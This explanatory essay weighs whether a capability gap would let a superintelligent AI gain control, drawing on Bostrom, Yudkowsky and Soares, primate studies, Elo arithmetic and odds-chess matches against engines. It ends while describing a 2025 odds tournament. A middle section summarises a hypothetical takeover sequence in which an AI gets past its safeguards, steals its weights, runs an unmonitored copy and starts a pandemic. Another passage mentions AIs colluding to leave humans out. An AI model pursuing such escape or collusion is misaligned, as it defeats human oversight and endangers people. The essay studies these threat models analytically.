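# How people judge capability gaps and the strategic advantage of superior intelligence

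## The claim and how a gap in capability is measured

Much of the debate about advanced artificial intelligence rests on an argument about superior intelligence. A machine far more capable than any person, the argument goes, could come to control the world's future even if it started with no army, little money and no legal standing. Some writers use this reasoning to explain why a machine that escaped its makers would be dangerous. Others use it to explain why the first government to own such a machine might dominate the rest. The argument has three premises:

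1. A machine could perform well above the best human level at most of the tasks that matter.
2. A large gap in capability lets the abler side win contests even when it has fewer resources.
3. Those wins add up to control before anyone else can respond.

The claim is only that the machine could take control. Concluding that it would do so requires a further premise about its goals, a subject with a large literature of its own.

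Capability here means how well an agent performs a given kind of task, regardless of its resources. A capability gap is the difference in capability between two agents, stated on a named scale. Resources are what an agent starts with apart from skill, such as troops, money, allies or chess pieces. Power is an agent's ability to change the world in line with its aims, even against opposition. A brilliant prisoner, for example, has a lot of capability but very little power. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task.

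The argument ends in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. An AI that destroyed both civilization and itself would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, so the third premise sets a stricter condition than a catastrophe requires.

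### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The statistician I. J. Good began this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument addresses how wide the gap could get but doesn't cover how the machine would turn its lead into control.

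In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared humans with other animals. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom argued that if machine brains came to surpass human brains, the fate of our species would depend on the machines in the same way.

The most forceful recent version of the claim is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes two descriptions of superintelligence from the book: a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and a machine "smarter than humanity collectively". The second standard is much higher, because humanity collectively runs chip factories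 and vaccine programmes, which no single person could do.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a war between humanity and a superintelligence to go like "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". That comparison describes a gap in resources, since the cavalrymen may well have been as clever as the soldiers with the modern guns. They claim that a gap in capability would quickly become a gap in resources, because the machine could find strategies nobody anticipates, think perhaps thousands of times faster than people, hold more in memory and copy itself in minutes. They think the outcome is easy to predict even though the path to it is not, much as a spectator can be sure that a chess engine will beat a beginner without knowing its next move.

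### Which premise the critics deny

Critics of the argument often talk past each other because they attack different parts of it. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the same book, roughly sorts them into two camps. Sceptics outside the AI industry mostly attack the claim that machines will surpass people, usually by saying that this is too far off to worry about, though few argue that it is impossible. Inside the industry, many people accept that superhuman AI is coming and that it will be powerful, but argue about whether anyone can give it good goals. The reviewer belongs to neither camp and thinks the weakest part of the argument is the claim that superhuman AI will be powerful.

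In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion in a way that fits the three premises fairly well. Believers in the dominance and extinction doctrines accept all three premises, but disagree about whether the machine's owners or the machine itself will end up in charge. Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human work and do it faster and more cheaply. Even those who foresee near-complete automation do not expect AI to bring the radically new capabilities that would let one actor prevail over everyone else.

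*Understanding AI* makes two separate objections to the power step. The first is that living organisms, wars and elections are too complex for anyone to predict well, however intelligent, so progress has to wait for slow experiments. This is a claim about headroom, meaning how far performance at a task could rise above the best human level. If battles are close to unpredictable, a superintelligence will not predict them much better than a good general does, and the gap at that task stays small. The second objection is that a rogue AI would begin with a huge material disadvantage against governments and corporations. This objection concerns how much power a capability gap would give the AI, and it can be made even if the gap is large.

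Most of the disagreement is over how big the capability gap is and how much advantage it gives. These can vary independently. Kraus, who also holds that intelligence is not the same as power, lists measures that would reduce what an AI could do with its capability without changing the capability itself: tighter security around model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), stricter controls at biology labs, and cheap language models that read everything a stronger model writes.

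The claim about speed also has critics. Paul Christiano, commenting on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Understanding AI predicts that the first superhuman system will be only slightly better than the smartest people and that rival laboratories will match it within months. The contest to worry about would then be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best AI.

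Kraus reports one reply from Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the other AIs to collude with each other and leave humans out, because nobody will know how to keep them on the human side. Another reply comes from the dominance doctrine, which, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, holds that rivals never catch up because, once AI systems do most of AI research, whoever is ahead improves fastest and even a small lead keeps growing. Neither reply settles the harder question of how large a lead would be decisive.

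### How often people argue from the gap itself

This premise is important, but it gets rather little direct discussion, at least in one large set of interviews. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to April 2025. The interviews typically run two to three hours, and guests have included many prominent AI researchers and executives.

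Language models did most of the reading. GPT-4.1 divided the transcripts by topic. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then separately summarized what each guest said about AI and broke the summaries into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion, its premises and the links between them. GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models labelled every premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a moral judgement, and marked whether the guest had stated or implied it.

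This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, of which 82 concerned extinction: 43 pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral. The researchers paired every optimist's chain with every pessimist's and looked for the earliest point where the two conflicted. For Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists on opposite sides, that point was whether designers can control an advanced AI at all. Across the 1,072 pairs that really disagreed, the earliest conflict was over a causal claim 37% of the time, a forecast 27% of the time and a moral judgement about 1% of the time. Those pairs all come from the same 69 conclusions, so they provide much less evidence than 1,072 independent disagreements would.

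A September 2026 revision uses a larger set of 7,477 pairs. Causal claims and forecasts are still roots more often than their share of all premises would predict. Definitions looked heavily over-represented in the earlier version but no longer do. The revision also includes a catalogue of the causal stories that guests told. One entry is almost purely the argument from the capability gap. In it, AI passes human intelligence, a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit lesser ones, humans cannot control or negotiate with it, and disaster follows. Six chains from four speakers fit that description. The entry for misaligned superintelligence, which focuses on the machine's goals, has 14 chains from 12 speakers, and the pessimistic entries on extinction total 115 chains.

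The figure of six out of 115 understates how often the arguments depend on the capability gap. Most of the misalignment chains need it too, since a machine with bad goals but no advantage over people would be only a nuisance. In the earlier version, 96% of all chains had at least one unstated premise, and guests left about half of their causal claims unstated. Speakers probably take for granted that the smarter side wins. The optimists rarely dispute this directly either. Their closest entries concern shortages of energy, materials and computing hardware. One optimist assumes an astronomically large gap and concludes that humans are safe because beings so different would have nothing to fight over.

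These counts are rough. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and passed 196 without reservation, but in the extinction debate the two working models' answers matched on the exact location of a conflict only about 60% of the time. The guests also all come from one interviewer, and 88% of them are men, so this influential group is not representative.

### Why "twice as intelligent" has no settled meaning

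Arguing directly about the gap requires a scale, and ordinary language does not provide one. "Twice as intelligent" could mean thinking twice as fast, making half as many mistakes, or solving problems that take a person twice as long. A machine could easily do one of these without the others. Doubling makes sense on a scale with a true zero and equal steps, like length or weight, and nobody has such a scale for general intelligence.

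An IQ score is a rank within the human population. Test makers compare a person's raw result with those of a reference group and then place the rank on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 puts someone in roughly the top 2%. It does not mean they are 30% cleverer than average, because the score shows how few people do as well, without measuring how much better the person thinks.

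The scale also stops working above the human range, which is the range that matters most to the argument about AI. On that bell curve, a score of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, and 76 billion is about nine times the number of people alive. The scale ranks people against other people, so "an IQ of 1,000" is a figure of speech.

### What an Elo rating measures

Chess has something better. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts a result. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

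E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. At 200 points it is 76%, at 400 points 91%, and at 800 points 99%.

Every 400-point difference in Elo rating multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose Anna outscores Ben ten to one and Ben outscores Carl ten to one. By the formula, Anna should then outscore Carl a hundred to one, which is the 99% at 800 points. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and it gives a definite prediction of how the players will score against each other. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, so here too it is meaningless to call a player rated 3,000 "twice as good" as one rated 1,500.

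A commenter under Grace's post mentions a match that offers a small test of whether human help can close the gap between two chess engines, which bears on the idea of taking advice from the second-best AI. The grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, working with the older engine Rybka (rated about 3050), played Stockfish 5 (rated 3290). If Naroditsky added nothing to Rybka, Stockfish's expected score from the 240-point difference was about 80%, or 3.2 points out of 4. It scored 3.5. Four games are too few to prove much, but they give no sign that human help closed the gap.

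A small advantage in each round of a contest becomes a larger one over many rounds. If there are no draws and no game affects the next, a player with a 64% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-25 match about 93% of the time and a best-of-101 match more than 99% of the time. The most natural reading of "wins add up to control" is that an AI could gain control by being slightly better at thousands of things in a row, without being overwhelmingly better at any one of them.

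The same arithmetic can also work against the stronger side. A player can lose some games and still win a match, but a plan whose every step has to work fails if any step does. With a 91% chance at each step, the equivalent of a 400-point lead, a ten-step plan succeeds only about 39% of the time. The takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as Kraus summarizes it, looks more like such a plan, in which the AI gets past its safeguards, steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy, gains access to biology labs, starts a pandemic, and continues from there. If the AI could fail at a step and try again unnoticed, its odds would be closer to those in the best-of-25 match. Its chances therefore depend heavily on whether its failures are visible and whether it survives them.

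### Why a rating in one game does not carry over to the world

An Elo rating summarizes results between players in one pool at one game, and has no meaning outside that pool. Games also differ in how much skill affects the result. Two competent adults will always draw at noughts and crosses, however much they differ in ability, and in a game of pure luck every rating would settle at the same value. We therefore can't infer from an 800-point lead at chess how far ahead the same machine would be at running a company or a war, even if it applied the same general ability to all three.

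Chess also favors the stronger player to an unusual degree. Understanding AI notes that both sides see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead, and the players start with equal resources, so even a small difference in intelligence can decide the game. None of these conditions holds in war. The review also notes that a human facing a chess engine can run a copy of it and play its moves, which makes the odds about even. Whether people could do the same against a superintelligence depends on whether they can get a copy that will work for them.

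A proper rating for power in the world would need many contests, from comparable starting positions, with results that everyone accepts. History has few contests like that. Most historical contests happened only once, between sides with very unequal resources, and it is hard to separate the winners' skill from their luck.

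## Humans and other apes

Bostrom's comparison between humans and other apes appeals to people who think the more capable side wins, because luck in any one battle matters less when whole species compete for hundreds of thousands of years. Gorillas and chimpanzees now survive only where people leave them enough forest and keep hunters out.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can stay in charge of their own future once machines are substantially more intelligent than they are. In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019) quoted in a Cato Institute review, he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow".

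Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues much as Bostrom did, but stresses that people would have to keep their power over such machines forever. The argument goes directly from "more intelligent" to "more powerful", and the main evidence for this step is the comparison with other apes.

Humans and other apes look like good evidence about the strategic advantage of superior intelligence because the biological difference seems modest and early humans had no head start in resources. Campanella (2024) points out that humans and gorillas share almost 98% of their genes. But a percentage of shared genes doesn't measure a difference in capability, since a few changes to how a brain grows could matter more than thousands of changes elsewhere. Human brains are also roughly three times the size of other apes' brains, which is a large biological difference.

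### Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, uses a comparison with chimpanzees to argue that the gap between people and machines could become much larger than any gap between people. He describes two drawings from his lectures. The first is a line with "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, which is the range people meet in daily life. On the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He puts Einstein so close to the village idiot because their brains have the same parts, with at most minor genetic tuning between them, and he adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart.

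The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". They couldn't settle the disagreement by measuring because the line has no units. Yudkowsky was thinking of the distance between brain designs. Hofstadter may have been thinking of what the brains produce, and two brains of nearly the same design can produce very different work.

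Yudkowsky also argues that the scale of intelligence extends well above humans. Human brains evolved for tasks such as hunting deer and arguing over meat, and people need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. If an important insight takes five minutes, a month of 16-hour days has room for 5,760 of them, far more than any scientist has. This is a reasonable case that there is some room to improve on human scientists, but the number is weak evidence because a five-minute insight may depend on years of earlier work.

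The blogger Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, tried to put numbers on the line. One candidate measure is the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times, against three times from chimpanzee to human), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2), so the same scores support both men's pictures.

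Alexander also compared brain volumes, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men and from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. He judged the range among the men to be about the same as the gap between the smallest brain in the sample and a chimpanzee's. That is a little generous, since the range is 450 and the gap is at least 550, but 450 is not tiny by comparison. He notes that brain size is a very weak proxy for intelligence.

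Russell's argument doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had objected that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell (2019) replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees. One side can be worse on some dimensions and still decide what happens to the other, as humans do with chimpanzees.

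Russell agrees with Kelly that a single scale does not fit AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues against ranking all minds on one line, because a very capable system may still fail at something obvious, and an excellent score on one kind of test doesn't establish broad ability. The gorilla problem survives this criticism. The criticism is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's claim that the human range is tiny, because a range can only be narrow at some task or by some measure.

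Human skill at chess, for example, varies widely. The best players have Elo ratings around 2,850, and a casual player might have about 1,000. Under the Elo formula, that difference corresponds to odds of roughly 40,000 to one in favor of the stronger player.

### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

To find out what biology alone contributes, a researcher would compare apes with humans who had not yet absorbed much culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) came fairly close in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees from two African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from an Indonesian care centre, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The tasks took each participant three to five hours in total, spread over several days.

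The study tested two explanations of human cleverness. The first is that humans have more general intelligence, with better memory, faster learning and sounder inference. It predicts that the children should beat the apes by a similar margin on every task. The second is that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that everything else is built on those skills. It predicts that children that young should do about as well as apes on tasks involving objects and much better on social tasks.

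In the physical tasks, participants had to track a hidden reward while its container moved, judge which of two quantities was larger, or use a stick to reach food. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution someone had shown them, follow a person's gaze, or use someone's cues to find a reward.

On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of trials right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. The chimpanzees beat the children at some tasks, such as adding quantities and using the stick, while the children did better when they had to work out a cause before acting.

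These results clearly favour the second explanation, but they are weaker evidence of how far apart the species are. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared toddlers with apes that were mostly much further along in development. Equal scores at those ages don't imply equal potential. A human also ran every test, which probably helped the children most on the social tasks.

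The physical half of the battery may also be too coarse. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys did largely as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. It seems more likely that the tests miss real differences than that monkeys, ravens, chimpanzees and toddlers understand objects about equally well.

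Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. If they are right, most of the cognitive difference between an engineer and a chimpanzee comes from what the engineer learned from other people.

### The cultural objection

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed this idea in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Some of his best evidence comes from European explorers who were stranded in places where local people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships and 129 men into the Canadian Arctic, where ice trapped them near King William Island. The men had ordinary human brains, good metal tools and more than a year to think about their situation, but they all died. Inuit families had lived in the area for centuries by hunting seals, wearing fur clothing and building snow houses. Roald Amundsen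 learned from the Inuit and did well during the two winters he spent on the same island from 1903.

The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in Australia in 1861 while eating a fern called nardoo that was a staple of the local Yandruwandha people. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that made it safe, but the explorers didn't copy the whole method, and the fern probably destroyed the vitamin B1 in their bodies. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

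Henrich argues that intelligence did not let these men work out how to live there. The knowledge they needed had built up over many generations, through small improvements that people copied from one another, often without anyone knowing why a particular step mattered. On this view, humans dominate other apes because they inherit a huge stock of methods, without which even a clever individual would struggle.

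In *Better without AI*, David Chapman, a former AI researcher, uses this against the argument from species. He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, that technologies giving people real power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and that the industrial revolution almost certainly owed nothing to any rise in innate intelligence. If intelligence alone produced power, humans should have become powerful much earlier than they did. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming fills roughly the last 4% of that time, and steam-powered industry less than the last 0.1%.

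Chapman overstates the first part. Long before farming, people with fire and spears had spread from Africa to Australia and the Americas, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. He is right about the later part, because no change in the brain can explain the difference between 1700 and 1900.

One reply is that culture itself takes ability, since chimpanzees had all that time too and never accumulated anything comparable. *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* finds support among the great apes for the idea that "you need to be smart to sustain culture", though with some puzzles in other animals. It also finds evidence that culture makes individual chimpanzees and orangutans smarter. Being near a culture isn't enough to absorb it, since the apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with human carers and still scored about half as well as toddlers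 on the social tasks.

This reply preserves part of the argument, since a modest biological difference did eventually lead to enormous power. But the ability that mattered was probably learning from others, and for most of human history it produced no technology we would find impressive.

Russell's work also suggests a strong reply to the claim that a superior mind would need thousands of years to gather what it needs. He expects any general-purpose AI to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race. Franklin's crew had no quick way to learn what the Inuit had worked out over centuries, but a language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

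The written record does have limits. In 1861 no library held the Yandruwandha method for preparing nardoo, and a lot of practical knowledge in laboratories and factories still exists only in people's skills and habits. The record also contains only what humanity already knows. To get ahead of everyone else, a machine would have to discover new things, and Understanding AI argues that such progress has to wait for slow experiments.

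Henrich's theory is also less reassuring about AI than Chapman's use of it implies. Henrich holds that larger and better-connected groups innovate more, because each person can borrow ideas from more people. Thousands of AI copies that instantly shared whatever any one of them learned would be a very well-connected group. Someone who believes that human power comes from culture should perhaps worry more about a large population of merely competent machines than about a single brilliant one.

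### How long AI took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky's drawing also seems to imply that an AI that improves steadily should pass through the human range almost at once, because that range is tiny. History can test this. Alexander once found it convincing and used Go as his example. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one, although six months earlier no program had beaten any professional in a fair game.

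He changed his mind after reading Katja Grace's work at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Grace found that most programs had improved gradually over decades. AI Impacts later published estimates of how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks, including Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) and the fast strategy video game StarCraft (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). These figures are now historical, since they stop at 2020.

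| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | superhuman | about 50 |
| English draughts | beginner | superhuman | over 30 |
| Go | beginner | superhuman | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 21 |
| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | untrained person | trained person | 3 |

Image classification is the exception, and its human benchmarks come from very few people. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (AI Impacts, 2020) based its beginner level on five people, who were the researchers and a few friends. Their median error rate was 19% with five guesses per picture. The expert level was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two trained annotators. A program beat the beginners in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another beat the expert in 2015 with 4.5%. Few people practise classifying photographs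 seriously, so someone with more practice might have stayed ahead for longer.

The worst human performance is often harder to measure than the best. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to measure how long AI took to progress from one to the other, but it changed direction, partly because developers had tested some programs only against experts.

Alexander considered several explanations for the slow crossings. Grace suggests that people differ a lot in ability, even though their brains share one design, because harmful mutations keep appearing. An engineer who sees that breaking a random part makes a machine worse learns little about how hard the machine would be to improve.

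Another possibility is that the brain did not evolve for chess. Alexander imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of blocks inside the game, and it is very slow however powerful the computer is. A poor chess player may be in a similar position, while a strong player can apply more of the brain's computing power to the problem. He notes that this explanation does not fit driving well. The brain should be well suited to driving, but in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

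He also suggests that programs are superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others, so their average performance stays within the human range for years.

More recent crossings have been quicker. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, and two AI systems reached gold a year later. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026) reports that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100% in July 2026. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (NDTV, July 2026). AI therefore went from silver to matching the best students in two years, though this covers only the top of the human range in mathematics.

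Yudkowsky agreed in 2025 that he had underestimated how long AI would take to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but he did not concede a mistake about how much room there is above Einstein. He added that this progress had so far taken less than 7% (about five years) of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the lower level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

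A crossing time depends on both the width of the human range and how fast AI is improving, so none of these times shows by itself how wide the range is. AI is now improving much faster than chess programs did in 1970. By METR's measure, the length of software task that models can finish doubles every few months. At today's pace, AI can cross a wide range in two years, even though a narrower one could have taken decades at the earlier pace. The early figures are evidence against the prediction that AI would go from dull to brilliant in days, but we can infer little from them about how far beyond people it can go.

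### How far one pair of species can carry the argument

Humans' power over gorillas and other apes is good evidence that a group can gain power over a physically stronger one without starting out richer. It is much weaker evidence of how likely this is or how fast it would happen.

Other apes didn't build humans, and couldn't inspect them, test them or agree to stop making them. People can do all of this with AI, at least until an AI is capable enough to prevent it. Humans also gained their power over other apes collectively. A lone, unarmed person in a forest has no power over the chimpanzees there, so the comparison fits a large population of cooperating machines better than a single machine that has just escaped from a laboratory.

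Writers on AI also tend to choose the animals that most clearly lost to humans. Rats are presumably further below humans in intelligence than chimpanzees are, on any scale that Yudkowsky or Hofstadter would accept. Yet rats thrive in most of the world's cities despite centuries of human efforts to get rid of them, while chimpanzees are endangered. Rats breed quickly, eat almost anything and live in places that are hard for people to reach, whereas chimpanzees have few young and need forests that people want for other purposes. Among animals, a larger gap in intelligence does not reliably mean a worse fate for the less intelligent species. Humans breed slowly, as gorillas do, but they live on every continent and would use all their knowledge to fight back against a more intelligent AI.

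## Chess with missing pieces

In an odds game of chess, the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. This lets us vary the starting balance between unequal sides, which we can't do with the rivalry between humans and gorillas. By the traditional count, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine, so each side normally starts with 39 points besides its king. A player who gives queen odds starts with 30. If the two players score equally over many games, the weaker player's extra queen has made up for the difference in skill. Odds games therefore measure how much material a skill advantage can replace, which ordinary chess ratings don't measure.

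### Respect for a stronger player

In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use odds chess to explain what they mean by intelligence. They expect that most people would still lose to the former world champion Magnus Carlsen if he started without a rook. The larger the difference in ability, the more pieces he would have to start without to make the game even.

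They also describe the respect that strong players earn. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, a sensible opponent looks for what they have missed. Yudkowsky and Soares call the general idea relative efficiency and define two forms of it. Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob within some domain if Bob can't predict any of the ways her predictions are wrong. She is instrumentally efficient relative to him if he can't predict any of the ways she is failing to reach her goals.

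Alice can be efficient in this sense and still make mistakes. Suppose very advanced aliens estimated the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their answer would be off, but we couldn't say whether it was too high or too low, because they would already have made any correction we could think of. Efficiency also requires a large gap in skill, since an opponent only moderately better than you will sometimes make a blunder you recognize. Carlsen is efficient relative to most people but not relative to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines.

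A player who is efficient relative to an opponent makes no mistakes that the opponent can foresee, but can still lose. A club player with an extra queen and two extra rooks could beat Carlsen without being able to improve on any of his moves. Similarly, if a superintelligence were efficient relative to us, we would be foolish to rely on it making a mistake we could foresee, but we might still have enough resources to win. Early odds matches against chess engines seemed to favor the side with more pieces, but the engines of the time also had a weakness people could foresee, which was that they played badly from behind.

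### Two early wins for the extra material

On 10 and 11 April 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, the 2019 computer world champion, which started each game without a knight. The time limit was 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move (Doggers, *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*). The match was the first formal one on record in which a grandmaster received knight odds in rapid chess, which is slower than blitz (a few minutes per game) and faster than classical (an hour or more).

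In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon recalls that he blundered the extra piece back almost immediately in the first game and lost. He won the other five. He found that his best plan was to simplify the position whenever he could, even when stronger moves were available. For example, he gave up a pawn to trade queens, and on the second day he chose an opening that locks the pawns together and leaves little room for tactics.

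Smerdon put the difference in playing strength at 900 Elo points, enough for the stronger side to score more than 99 points in 100 ordinary games. With an extra knight, he scored 83% over six games, the expected score for a player rated 280 points above his opponent. On these figures, the knight was worth nearly 1,200 points. Six games are too few to measure its value precisely, but the knight probably made up for the whole gap.

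In a survey before the match, three-quarters of respondents predicted a resounding win for Komodo, and very few predicted a close result. Smerdon suspects that people weighing two overwhelming advantages against each other focus on one and neglect the other. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, a developer of Komodo, came close with his forecast that the engine would lose 4–2, according to Smerdon's *Komodo vs Smerdon*.

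In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried the same thing with a much weaker human player. Titotal estimated their own Elo rating at 1100 and Stockfish 14's at 3549, a gap that implies about a one in 1.3 million chance of titotal winning an ordinary game. With an extra queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, titotal lost the first and third games and won the second and fourth.

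Rook odds were far harder, even though a rook is nominally worth one point less than two bishops. titotal lost about 20 games before managing a draw, and took about 30 more to win one. A rook usually sits in its corner until late in the game, so in the opening titotal was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had lost most of the lead by the time the extra rook came into play. At knight odds, titotal lost every game badly.

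titotal concluded that some level of resource imbalance will always be too much for any intelligence to overcome, and that humanity might have such an advantage over a rogue AI if it discovered the AI early. But resources only help someone who knows how to use them. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a strong tournament player, even with an extra queen. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 in games between players rated 2400 and 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weaker players lose pieces so often that one extra piece matters less.

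Stockfish was a poor stand-in for a clever opponent in trouble. It chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against those replies, so its calculations don't single out the move most likely to fool a person. titotal noticed this too, and suggested that a human grandmaster might do better at rook odds by setting traps that an amateur would miss.

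### Engines trained to play from behind

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on the design of AlphaZero, the program Google DeepMind used to master chess in 2017. In early 2024, its volunteer developers adapted it to odds games, in which it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. They used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. At first, this wasn't enough against grandmasters. David Navara beat it 7–3 with an extra knight in March 2024, according to VnExpress' Vietnamese news report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*.

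Leela Chess Zero without a queen was already a much harder opponent for amateurs than Stockfish had been. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put it at around 1800 in rapid games on Lichess, a free chess site whose ratings run well above official ones. titotal had a rapid rating of 1600 there and would probably have lost more games than they won against Leela, even with the extra queen that had made Stockfish easy to beat.

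The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match in which the new network gave the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman knight odds and beat him with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. The handicap and time limit were the same as in Smerdon's match. Leela scored 83%, the same percentage Smerdon had scored with the extra knight. If the two grandmasters were equally strong, engines had gained about 560 rating points at this handicap in four and a half years.

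Slower games still favored the human. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion, played eight games against Leela at knight odds. He had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved almost instantly (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five, according to scores that Kaufman, by then working on Leela, reported in a forum discussion (Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025). The next day Fabiano Caruana, the world number two, played nine blitz games with an extra knight and lost 8.5–0.5.

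A few months later, Hikaru Nakamura played Leela in blitz with an extra rook, having already lost 14–2 with an extra knight. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, but he still lost 9.5–4.5.

The toughest test of rook odds took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the event tested whether an extra rook is enough for a master to beat a superhuman engine in classical chess. For decades, the answer had obviously been yes. The 19 players met at a chess club, so they couldn't secretly use computers, and they could win prize money for wins and draws. They had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move. Leela played up to 12 games at once on Kaufman's home computer, at blitz speed.

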